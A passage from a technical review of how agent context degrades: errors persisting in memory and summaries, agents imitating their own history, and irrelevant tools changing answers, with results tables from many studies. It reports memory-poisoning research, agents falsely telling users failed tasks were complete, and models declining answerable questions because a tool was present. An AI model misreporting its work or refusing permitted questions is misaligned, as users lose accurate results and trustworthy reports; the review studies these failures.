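| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

This is good evidence for the third step, because the conversations were the same up to the false statement and the effect almost vanished when the researchers removed that statement from both places. It is weaker evidence of how often errors reach the memory, because the researchers analysed only conversations in which the false statement had reached it. The error gradually faded when the model rewrote a single memory after each turn, but it remained when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry.

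*MemDoctor* (2026) found stronger effects in an agent whose memory held both text and images. Planting wrong values in the memory raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in the memory. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or the original images still supported the right answer.

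This may help explain a much weaker effect found in security research. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), false information in memory changed only 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, networking and machine learning. Phi3-14b changed 34% of its cybersecurity answers, whereas GPT-5.4-Mini changed none in cybersecurity or networking and fewer than 1% in machine learning. A capable model can answer such questions from its training, but training doesn't cover which file contains a particular bug, so the model may be less able to resist false statements in an agent's working notes.

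### Errors carried by summaries and stored rules

When a harness summarises the history, it can record a guess as a fact. Kwon tested this with mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that extract facts from conversations and store them for later use. When told that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, mem0 recorded Alice's clearance as "admin". Both products made this kind of change every time, while a system that stored the original wording never did. A fact that was once true can also stay in memory after it becomes false, if the memory never receives the correction.

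The wording affected what the agents did next. In Kwon's test, an agent had to decide whether to grant requests from Alice, whose true clearance was "viewer". When the agent's memory contained a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, all five models granted every request that an administrator could make, 81% of the total. When the statement included "probably", the two Claude models wrongly granted none, and the other three wrongly granted between 24% and 40% of all requests. Naming an official system as the source of the flat statement made no difference. The scenarios were few and artificial, but they show how a summary can do harm just by leaving out a "probably".

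When Kwon warned the agents not to trust the memory, they stopped granting requests wrongly, but they also referred every request for review when the memory was correct. The three models that Kwon tested decided every request correctly when they could also consult a reliable directory of clearances. This agrees with *MemDoctor*'s finding that other evidence limits the damage.

Compaction tends to remove such evidence, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that it does so when the agent has the least room left to notice and correct a mistake. The summary may also mix findings with intentions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most instruct the summarising model to include decisions and next steps. If that model writes that the agent should repair the file that reads dates, the agent cannot tell afterwards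 whether a test pointed to that file or the model guessed. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the history before the harness discards that history, and deleting unsupported entries.

Errors can also pass from one task to the next. Some agents keep general rules drawn from earlier tasks, such as "look in the kitchen first". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a false rule can return after it is deleted. While the rule is in use, it influences the agent's actions, and a record of those actions is stored. When the agent later draws new rules from that record, it may derive the same false rule again.

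Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory across three models and three benchmarks. Agents that stored raw records of past tasks did better than agents that stored rules in seven of the nine combinations, and the other two were nearly tied. Storing both was worse than storing raw records alone, also in seven of nine. In the worst case, Llama 4 Scout's success rate in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, was 20.0% with raw records and 7.2% with both. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of false rules, since raw records also contain details that a rule leaves out. The evidence that old errors reappear in new rules is correlational. The best results on average came from an agent that could write new guidance for each task from the raw records and discarded it afterwards, which suggests that guidance itself was not the problem.

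It is less clear how much damage summaries do in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks and found that no compaction method consistently beat the agents' default summaries. Even saving the full earlier context to a file the agent could consult gave no consistent advantage. If errors in summaries often ruined such runs, access to the original should have helped, unless the agents rarely used it. But as the title suggests, benchmark tasks may tolerate compaction better than other work.

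### Whether to keep failed actions in view

Ji (2025), one of the developers of the general-purpose agent Manus, recommends in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* leaving failed actions and their error messages in the context, rather than removing them to prevent further errors. Ji says a model that sees both becomes less likely to repeat the action, while "erasing failure removes evidence". Ji presents this as the team's experience and gives no measurements.

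The two views concern different kinds of content. A failed edit followed by a test report accurately records something that did not work, while a note that places the bug in the wrong file is false and has nothing beside it to correct it. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Nam and colleagues, nothing in the history marked the wrong answers as wrong, so the models had no failure to learn from. The coding agent should therefore keep the failed edit and its test report, and correct or delete the note.

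Some of Wang and colleagues' results support Ji's advice. They tested Reflexion, in which an agent writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and keeps the notes for later. It did better than ReAct, which keeps no such notes, in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, although in one of them by only 0.3 percentage points. With Llama 4 Scout, the success rate in ALFWorld was 29.3% with ReAct and 46.7% with Reflexion. ExpeL, which draws general rules from past attempts, achieved only 7.2% there. Reflexion analyzes the failure as well as recording it, so the comparison does not show how much the record alone would help.

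Keeping failures in the context has limits, even when error messages accompany them. Ji also warns that models imitate the pattern of actions in their context. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. The team responded by slightly varying the wording and format. Nam and colleagues describe a familiar case in which a user keeps pasting the same error message into a chat and the model keeps proposing the same failed repair, until a new session produces one that works. They offer this as an illustration rather than a finding. To measure how much an error message protects against repeated failures, an experiment could replace only the message with neutral text, keeping the failed action and the context length fixed.

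## Context distraction: repeating history instead of planning

Breunig's definition of context distraction makes three independent claims: a model imitates its own history, it uses its trained-in knowledge less as the context grows, and these problems begin once the context reaches a certain length. Several experiments, mostly on small and medium-sized models, confirm the imitation, but it also occurs in short contexts. The evidence on the second claim is limited, and some of it suggests the opposite. The lengths Breunig cites come from an anecdote and a test of something else.

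### The remark about 100,000 tokens

The Pokémon agent that supplied the example of poisoning also supplies one of distraction. Google's researchers report that once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended toward "favoring repeating actions from its vast history rather than synthesizing novel plans". They call this evidence anecdotal, and use it to distinguish between looking something up in a long context and using a long context to reason over many steps.

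The remark is not supported by a count of repeated actions or a comparison with the same agent on a shorter history. Some repetition is normal in a game where players walk the same routes and fight the same kinds of battles. The harness also replaced old actions with summaries, so the agent may have repeated some actions because it could no longer see them. The remark does not mention knowledge from training either. Breunig added that part of the definition, and the TEA episode suggests the opposite.

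### Copying the most frequent action

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation with a much simpler game. A model repeatedly chooses among ten buttons, each with its own average reward, to collect as much reward as it can. The prompt lists the button and reward from every earlier step. To find out whether repetition alone influences the next choice, the researchers wrote histories of random choices and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. They then recorded whether the model chose the most frequent button, the button with the best reward so far, or any other.

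The smallest model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, whatever its reward, and became more certain the more often the button appeared. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and became less certain as the repetitions increased.

The larger model had a different weakness, which the researchers call greediness. It settled early on whichever button had given the best rewards so far. In 50 steps, it tried only about 65% of the ten buttons when it wrote out its reasoning, and about 25% when it didn't. Both models kept pressing the same button, but only the small one was copying its history, so repetition in an agent's log does not show that the agent is imitating its history.

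A hundred such lines are perhaps 2,000 tokens, so frequency bias can occur without a long context. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training models to continue existing text. Sinha and colleagues explain self-conditioning the same way.

### Conversational inertia

An agent's history has the same form as a prompt with worked examples. Language models are good at following such examples, so developers often include a few solved problems in a prompt. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that models also treat their own earlier responses as examples to follow, even poor ones, and call this conversational inertia.

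Part of the evidence comes from the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the token being produced. If a model copies an earlier response word by word, the first token of the new response should attend to the first token of the old one, the second to the second, and so on. This appears as a diagonal line on a chart with the new tokens along one side and the old ones along the other.

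Wan and colleagues measure the strength of these lines. Let A(i, k, j) be the attention that token i of the current response pays to token j of the k-th earlier response. For a response of n tokens, the diagonal attention is

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ A(i, k, j), with j running from i − 5 to i + 5.

The margin of five tokens allows for small differences in wording. The researchers use the model's last layer and average over its attention heads, the parts that compute attention in parallel.

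As the history grew, attention to the model's earlier responses rose steadily, while attention to messages from the environment stayed about the same and attention to the instructions fell. The environment's messages had also accumulated, so the amount of text alone does not explain the difference. But agents usually write every response in the same format, which could produce diagonal lines even if they don't copy their earlier decisions. Wan and colleagues say they have not shown that diagonal attention causes poor performance.

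They then compared agents given their full history with agents given only the last six rounds. A round is one message from the environment and one response from the agent. The eight environments were mostly games and puzzles. The table shows the scores of two of their three models.

| Environment | Qwen3-8B, full history | Qwen3-8B, last six rounds | GPT-4o-mini, full history | GPT-4o-mini, last six rounds |
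|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 39.0 | 74.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.0 | 68.2 | 62.0 | 52.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 23.3 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 37.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 67.5 | 71.3 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 63.5 | 67.5 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Hangman | 75.1 | 85.3 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| 2048 (merging tiles) | 65.6 | 66.9 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| Rush Hour (sliding blocks) | 40.3 | 45.8 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
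| Average | 54.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 | 66.0 |

Qwen3-8B did better with the short history in every environment. GPT-4o-mini did clearly better with the full history in ALFWorld and WebShop, where it helps to remember which cupboards or products the agent has already checked. On average, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the short history, but only because of the maze. Across the other seven environments, it scored about one point higher with the full history.

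A shorter history also means a shorter context, so these scores do not separate the effect of imitation from that of length. (The "full" history was itself limited to between 20 and 50 rounds in some environments.) Wan and colleagues came closer to separating the two in a further maze experiment. They placed an agent at the same starting point with the same goal each time, and gave it one of two invented four-move histories. In one history the agent had come by a direct route (left, left, up, up), and in the other it had gone back and forth (right, left, right, left).

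Agents with the back-and-forth history did far worse over the next 60 steps. When the harness kept only the last six rounds, they scored 3.1. The planted moves left the context after a few steps, but by then the model had added its own copies. When the harness let the history grow to twelve rounds and then deleted all but the latest round, the score after the same bad start was 32.8. The two methods keep about the same amount of history on average, so the difference is probably because the deletion breaks the pattern.

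### Reusing a call that used to work

The maze agents copied bad moves, but agents may also copy a good action after it has stopped working. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Experience Rot*. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent first completed a task on one version. It then received a similar task, either on the same version, where its experience was still valid, or on the other, where it was outdated. A third group had no earlier task. The test covered six models, including Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

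In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash schedules a meeting and puts the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests". The user next asks for an event titled "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The tool definition in the context lists the field as "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service ignores the unknown field, stores an event without participants and replies that it has accepted the request. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model uses "guests" and succeeds.

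The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed correctly, averaged over the six models.

| What changed, and where the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field or value; the tool definition lists the new one | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| A field or value; only the documentation lists it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The meaning of a number; only the documentation explains it | 88% | 100% | 42% |
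| The meaning of a number; the documentation does not explain it | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The contrast is most striking in the bottom row, where experience raises success from 63% to 100% but outdated experience lowers it to 23%. In these tasks, the documentation might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is highest. Agents without experience had to guess, and were right whenever the service followed the usual convention. The earlier request had included the rule for its version, but the final request did not, so an agent with outdated experience had a false rule in its context and nothing to contradict it. Every agent reasonably followed that rule at first, and the 23% of runs that succeeded were those in which the agent later corrected itself. This failure resembles poisoning by an outdated fact more than distraction.

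The top row is better evidence of imitation, because the correct field was in the context and agents without experience used it. The histories with valid and outdated experience were alike in length and form, so length cannot explain the gap. In most of the earlier tasks where a field or structure later changed, the agent had not looked at the documentation, so only its own call and the old tool definition showed the old format. In 61% of these runs it still repeated the old field. In one GLM run, the agent noticed that the field had disappeared from the tool definition and continued: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

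Experience also made agents much less likely to search the documentation before their first change. Agents without experience did this in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning and the documentation explained it. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, did it in at most 6% of runs. Agents rarely noticed the resulting failures. They told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation.

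In the tasks where agents had complete documentation and precise tool definitions, runs that began with the old usage almost always failed unless the agent checked the result. Agents read back what the service had stored in 97 of these runs, and 94 of those succeeded. Of the 184 runs without this check, 183 failed. The averages therefore obscure large differences between models. Qwen3.8-Flash, which checked every time, succeeded in all of these tasks when given outdated experience, while MiniMax-M3, which never checked, succeeded in 5%.

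Xu and colleagues tried several remedies, with the results below. A dash means that they did not test the combination.

| Added for agents with outdated experience | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| A version number and a notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | – |
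| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | – |
| The documentation itself, next to the request | 99% | – |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

The notice of a change barely helped. The instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) made results worse. Agents followed it in the earlier task but almost never in the final one, apparently because they thought they already knew the format. When the same instruction was placed next to the request, every agent searched the documentation, but this didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Reading back the result worked in both settings, although it more than doubled the number of model calls. Having the service return the stored object after every change raised success to 79%. In most of the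 remaining failures, the returned object was wrong and the agent did not correct it.

Imitation can also help. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time, because they copied the check along with the call. Without that step, they succeeded 58% of the time. Studies that use invented histories may therefore underestimate or overestimate the problem, depending on which behaviors the histories contain.

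The tests used small artificial services with one change at a time, and none of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026. Xu and colleagues had mostly fixed their predictions in advance for the tests with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation.

### Whether models neglect what they learned in training

In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested how context length changes the influence of knowledge a model learned in training. For each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they chose 300 questions that the model always answered the same way from memory. They then gave the model a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer, and added irrelevant text. They varied only the amount of irrelevant text, up to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral and 120,000 for Llama.

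Both models were less likely to give the passage's answer when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For Llama, this gap grew with context length, to as much as 10 percentage points. In the contradictory cases, the share of answers that followed trained-in knowledge also rose with length, though it remained a minority. That share should have fallen if context distraction meant that a longer context pushes out trained-in knowledge.

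A second experiment suggests how both might be true. Fu and colleagues gave the same models STRING, a modified way of encoding token positions that helps them find information in a long context. The models did better on questions whose answer was in the context but worse on those they had to answer from memory, even when the context was entirely irrelevant. A model may answer from memory when it struggles to find a passage among 100,000 tokens, and rely too much on its context once it gets good at finding things. The best models of late 2026 are far better at retrieval than the two in this study, so Breunig's claim might fit them better, but this is an inference from one modification of two small models.

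The two claims may also concern different things. Fu and colleagues measured whether a model remembers a fact, such as who wrote a book, while the Pokémon agent allegedly failed at a skill, forming new plans. An agent could rely more on remembered facts and less on its ability to plan. The results of *Experience Rot* fit this reading. Agents without experience often searched the documentation, so the models had evidently learned to do that, but one earlier successful task was enough to stop them. This is a kind of neglect, though it didn't require a long context.

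A model's memory and its context do not always compete. In another test, Fu and colleagues asked models for the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. The model has to recall that this was Albert Camus and then find a planted sentence about Camus in a long text. When the text also contained three similar sentences about other people, Qwen2.5 72B scored about 99%, averaged over many text lengths, and Llama 3.1 70B about 75%. Two models of similar size can differ considerably in how well they combine memory and context.

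### Whether there is a threshold

If distraction began at a certain context length, agents should rarely repeat themselves below it and do so much more often above it. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to check by counting loops, which it defines as tool calls that repeat an earlier call with the same arguments and return the same result. Rerunning a test after changing the program does not count as a loop if the result is new.

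Their main test, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling functions. With its full history in the context, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs, which averaged about 24,000 tokens. Loops made up 2.3% of steps 1 to 5, 6.8% of steps 6 to 10, 11.3% of steps 11 to 15 and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Part of this increase is unrelated to context, since later steps have more earlier calls to repeat and the easier tasks have finished by then.

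*Experience Rot* controls for this better. With outdated experience, success fell from 46% after one earlier task in the conversation to 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience it stayed between 97% and 100%, so the longer conversation did no harm by itself. The imitation began with the first example and grew stronger as more were added.

These experiments used contexts much shorter than 100,000 tokens, so they do not rule out a further change beyond that length. But imitation clearly starts earlier, even before the 32,000 tokens of the Databricks study. The number of similar actions in the history, and how recently the pattern last broke, seem more useful to monitor than the number of tokens.

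### Clearing or summarising the history

If an agent imitates its history, deleting most of that history should help. Wan and colleagues found that periodic clearing, as in the maze, raised Qwen3-8B's average across the eight environments to 68.9 and GPT-4o-mini's to 71.1. Both scores were higher than when the agent kept only the last six rounds, although the average amount of history was similar. Replacing the deleted rounds with a summary gave 68.8 and 67.5. The researchers conclude that summaries help mainly by removing the old responses, and that the summary text contributes little.

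Clearing history can remove information the agent needs. In 50 household tasks, Wan and colleagues compared periodic clearing, which at times leaves up to twelve rounds of history, with keeping a constant six. Periodic clearing did better by at least 30 percentage points in nine tasks and worse by that much in only one. The longer history helped when the agent had to remember what it had already inspected, but it could also keep the agent stuck. In one task, an unexpected result led the agent to output "exit" repeatedly until the harness next cleared the history.

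Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the case for deletion. At 300 points in CodeGym runs, they had Qwen3-8B choose its next action with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Summarising the history once it exceeded 4,096 tokens raised the share of runs with loops from 29.0% to 57.3%, and cutting off old history raised it to 65.3%. Even with a version of Wan and colleagues' clearing, which kept six of twelve rounds, 37.0% of runs had loops.

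The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In the maze, the agent receives its position, the goal and the nearby walls at every step, so it can choose a sensible move without remembering anything. In CodeGym, an agent may have to keep track of which parts of a problem it has already dealt with. If the harness deletes the record of a call, the agent, like those in *T1*, repeats the call because it has no evidence that the work is done. Keeping the call and its result lets the agent see that it can move on, but a long run of similar actions may lead it to continue in the same way. The coding agent could therefore keep its failed edits and test reports as short notes instead of forty nearly identical messages.

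*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) supports this with agents that repeatedly try to improve a research result. One group saw about six recent attempts in full and nothing older. Another saw a single summary of the older attempts, and a third used "folding", which gave it access to many more attempts in a compact form. All three groups found improvements at a similar rate during the first tenth of the run. After that, the folding group found them 18% more often than the group with only recent attempts and 24% more often than the summary group. Folding and the summary both used about 12,100 tokens, so what they preserved mattered more than their length.

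Summaries can also make an agent overconfident. In a test of web research, Wan and colleagues gave an agent only summaries of earlier rounds. It answered before its step limit in 63.7% of runs, and 37.4% of those answers were correct. With six rounds of real history and no summary, it answered early in 30.9% of runs, and 61.0% of those answers were correct. The overall scores differed little, at 27.7% and 29.3%. In the failed runs that the researchers examined, the summaries often presented uncertain findings as definite, the same fault that Kwon found in stored memories.

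### Training agents out of loops

Better records alone did not stop the loops. Qwen3-8B still looped in 52% to 63% of runs when the harness added a list of every executed call to the summary, or a ledger of actions already tried. In a quarter of all runs with ordinary summaries, it repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent proposed such calls as often as before and solved no more tasks.

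The DeLoop method therefore trains the model itself. Whenever an agent loops and later does something else, DeLoop pairs the repeated call, labeled as worse, with the first later action that was not a loop, labeled as better. In one run, an agent searched a grid for unvisited servers three times and received the same server each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. In the resulting pair, marking the server is labeled as better than searching again. Training then makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one in the same context. This requires no correct answers or human ratings, and the model can learn from failed runs.

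With summaries in use, training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs reduced the share of its runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run from 15 steps to fewer than five. Training on random pairs of actions from the model's own runs had no such effect. But the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Larger models improved more on this measure. Qwen3-32B solved 44.8% of tasks after training, up from 37.7%, and the share of its runs with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%.

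Before training, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in every model the researchers compared. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, the failure rates were 48% with a loop and 12% without. Training removed nearly all of Qwen3-8B's loops, but the model still failed about three-quarters of its tasks. In many of the runs with loops, looping was probably a sign that the agent was stuck rather than the reason it failed. Part of the effect of training was that the agent gave up sooner. At points where it had previously looped, it ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. On the tasks it answered early, it was right exactly as often as before, in about a fifth of the steps.

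A version trained on several kinds of task also looped less in four other environments, but it did not reliably succeed more often. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the share of runs containing a loop fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, 83.5% of runs still contained a loop after training.

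## Context confusion: irrelevant material that changes behaviour

Context confusion occurs when a model uses irrelevant material in its context and responds worse as a result. Some irrelevant material is almost always present. The coding agent may need only three or four of its tools to fix a failing test, but the harness sends every tool's definition with each call.

The kind of irrelevant material matters. Some is plainly irrelevant, such as a currency converter in the coding agent's tool list or a chapter of a novel placed around a fact. Near-duplicates closely resemble what the model needs, as when a list contains functions named run_tests and run_test_suite. A tool that publishes the finished program is plausible, because it belongs to the coding agent's work, but unneeded while the test still fails. Material that contradicts the right item comes under context clash.

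Breunig argues that a model has to pay attention to everything in its context, even if it is irrelevant. This is nearly true of the attention mechanism, but it doesn't follow that all irrelevant material does harm.

### How items compete for attention

An attention head gives each item in the context a score for how well it matches the model's current query. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. If item i has the score sᵢ, its weight is

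wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the items. The weights always add up to 1, so one item can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose the relevant item scores 8 and 1,000 other items score 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant item gets 2,981/3,981 of the weight, or 75%. If the other items are near-duplicates that score 5, each adds about 148 to the sum instead of 1, and the relevant item's share drops to 2%. The table shows two more cases.

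| Competitors of an item that scores 8 | Weight of that item |
|---|---|
| 1,000 items scoring 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 items scoring 0 | 23% |
| 1,000 items scoring 5 | 2% |
| 999 items scoring 0 and one scoring 8 | 43% |

In this example, making the competitors similar does more damage than multiplying their number by ten, and a single competitor with an equal score takes almost half of the weight. The formula also supports the literal version of Breunig's claim, because exp(s) is never zero, so every item gets some weight. But each of the 1,000 items scoring 0 gets only 0.025%, which may be too little to affect the response.

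The scores in this example are invented. A real model has many attention heads (272 in the small model Gemma 3 4B), each with its own scores, and some of Gemma's layers cover only nearby tokens. A low weight in one head does not mean that the model will answer wrongly. Still, The Decoder reports that Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind described the problem similarly in May 2025, saying that a model given many tokens has to divide its attention across all of them.

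In September 2026, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They use "context poisoning" to mean any loss of accuracy caused by added text that doesn't change the right answer. The added text doesn't have to contain an error, so in Breunig's terms the effect is confusion.

The theorem treats the scores of irrelevant items as random and asks whether any of them comes out high enough to draw attention away from the relevant one. If each item stays below that level with probability q, all N of them do so with probability q^N. Accuracy can then be at most

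a₀ + (1 − a₀) × q^N,

where a₀ is the accuracy the model would reach without using the relevant item, for example by guessing. With q = 0.999, the chance that no item interferes is 90% for 100 items but only 37% for 1,000. To keep up, the relevant item's score has to rise roughly with √(2 ln N), from about 3.0 standard deviations above the average competitor for 100 items to 4.3 for 10,000.

N counts only the items that compete, and nobody can tell from a context in advance how many there are. Ghaffari and colleagues also measured attention in two small open models and found that the scores did not follow the distribution the theorem assumes. In the same trials, Gemma 3 4B answered every question correctly. The theorem gives a reason to expect trouble from similar material, but only experiments on a model's answers can show whether it fails.

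### Filler, near-duplicates and decoys

In tests by Ghaffari and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B always found a secret code in a text, even when 400 unrelated sentences (about 5,400 tokens) surrounded the code. It also found the right code when up to 100 other sentences gave codes with a different label, such as "backup code".

Accuracy fell sharply when the other sentences had the same wording as the true one and differed only in the number. The researchers kept the total at 50 sentences and varied how many were decoys of this kind, with 15 trials for each number of decoys. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows how often a model would be right if it picked one of the matching codes at random.

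| Decoys among the 50 sentences | Correct answers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a few confusable decoys cause most of the damage. But if the sentences differ only in the number, the context doesn't identify the right code, and even a careful human reader would have to guess. The results are close to what guessing would produce. This is a test of contradictory information, and it shows little about whether a model can pick out the right item when the context identifies it.

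Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Each context held 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens, and the question concerned one of them, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Depending on the version, the other 299 records were unrelated notes, other kinds of facts from the same fictional world, identically worded records about other characters, or identically worded records about characters with the same surname. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes with the unrelated notes or the other kinds of facts. With identically worded records about other characters, Claude answered 89% of questions correctly and GPT-4.1 97%. Accuracy was no lower when the characters shared a surname, at 100% for Claude and 98% for GPT-4.1.

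Since the length stayed the same, any real difference must come from the type of record. But the differences are small. Claude scored 89%, with four wrong answers out of 36, and more than a third of the calls to it had failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 made two mistakes in 60, both times citing the correct record but giving the wrong answer. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant.

Chroma's study also tested near-duplicates. The question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the distractors were similar sentences, such as advice from a college professor. According to the annotated talk on hamel.dev, the researchers added zero, one or four distractors. Performance fell as the number of distractors rose. Four sentences add little to a text of thousands of tokens, so the added length probably doesn't explain the drop.

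With four distractors, GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, often one taken from a distractor. Claude models more often declined to answer. A confident wrong answer is worse for an agent that works unsupervised, because its next steps will build on it.

### The first evidence from tool lists

Most writing about context confusion concerns tools. The best-known example, which Breunig cited, is a small, compressed model with eight billion parameters that failed with 46 tools and succeeded with 19. The test comes from *Less is More*, a paper about running agents on small devices. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in *Less is More* as showing the model only the tools most similar to the request, which cut execution time by up to 70%.

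A test on one small model can show that a long tool list is sometimes enough to make such a model fail. That is a good reason for someone who runs agents on a phone to shorten the list. The test can't show how often this happens or whether larger models fail the same way, and it leaves open whether irrelevance or length caused the failure.

Breunig's other source was the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of how well models call functions. Models did worse on it when they had more than one function to choose from. Repantis and colleagues point out that the leaderboard often offers only a few functions per question, so it is a poor guide to how models handle lists of dozens or hundreds. The leaderboard also includes questions for which no function is relevant, and gives a model credit for not calling any. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) note in *When Tools Get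 in the Way* that this scoring leaves a gap, because a model that ignores an irrelevant tool may still fail to answer the question.

### One unneeded tool

Paturi and colleagues tested this gap directly. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and asked each one with and without a tool that was from the same subject but could not answer the question. For example, they paired a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather with a tool that looked up a city's current weather. The question was worded identically both times, and the prompt contained no instruction to use or avoid the tool.

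Across six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. The last column of the table shows the share when the prompt also contained an instruction that tools are optional.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool | Correct with tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
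| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Unnecessary calls explain only part of the loss. Llama called the tool in three-quarters of its runs, but Flash-Lite rarely did and still lost 76 points. Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather tool in its context, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. The losses were largest when the question was closely related to the tool's purpose. When the tool calculated definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one, the median model answered 37% correctly, compared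 with 91% for questions about units of measurement.

This is the clearest evidence of confusion in a tool list, because adding a single definition changed the answers to questions that the models could answer. Competition for attention is a poor explanation, since one definition adds little text and the instruction raised the average to 88% despite making the context longer still. The paper describes the instruction as a single sentence, but it has four. It tells the model that tools are optional and do not limit its general knowledge, that it should use one only when a question requires it, and that it should otherwise answer directly.

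The instruction raised Llama's score by 45.6 points and Flash-Lite's by 41.0. Its effect on questions that did need the tool was mixed. Llama's accuracy on those questions rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and Flash-Lite's rose from 78.8% to 95.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, and GPT-OSS used the tool on only 72.4% of these questions, down from 94.4%.

An earlier successful tool call did not reliably help. When the conversation already contained a question that needed the tool and a successful call, Llama's accuracy on the unrelated questions rose from 38.0% to 65.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro got slightly worse. Of the 1,056 answers that had become wrong when the tool was added, 410 became correct again, while 232 others became wrong for the first time. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each model answered each question only once per condition.

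GPT-OSS and Grok were almost unaffected, so the effect depends on how the model responds to tools. Size alone does not explain the difference, as GPT-OSS has 20 billion parameters and Llama 70 billion. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and a Google Gemini model graded the answers, including those of the three Gemini models.

### Hundreds of tools

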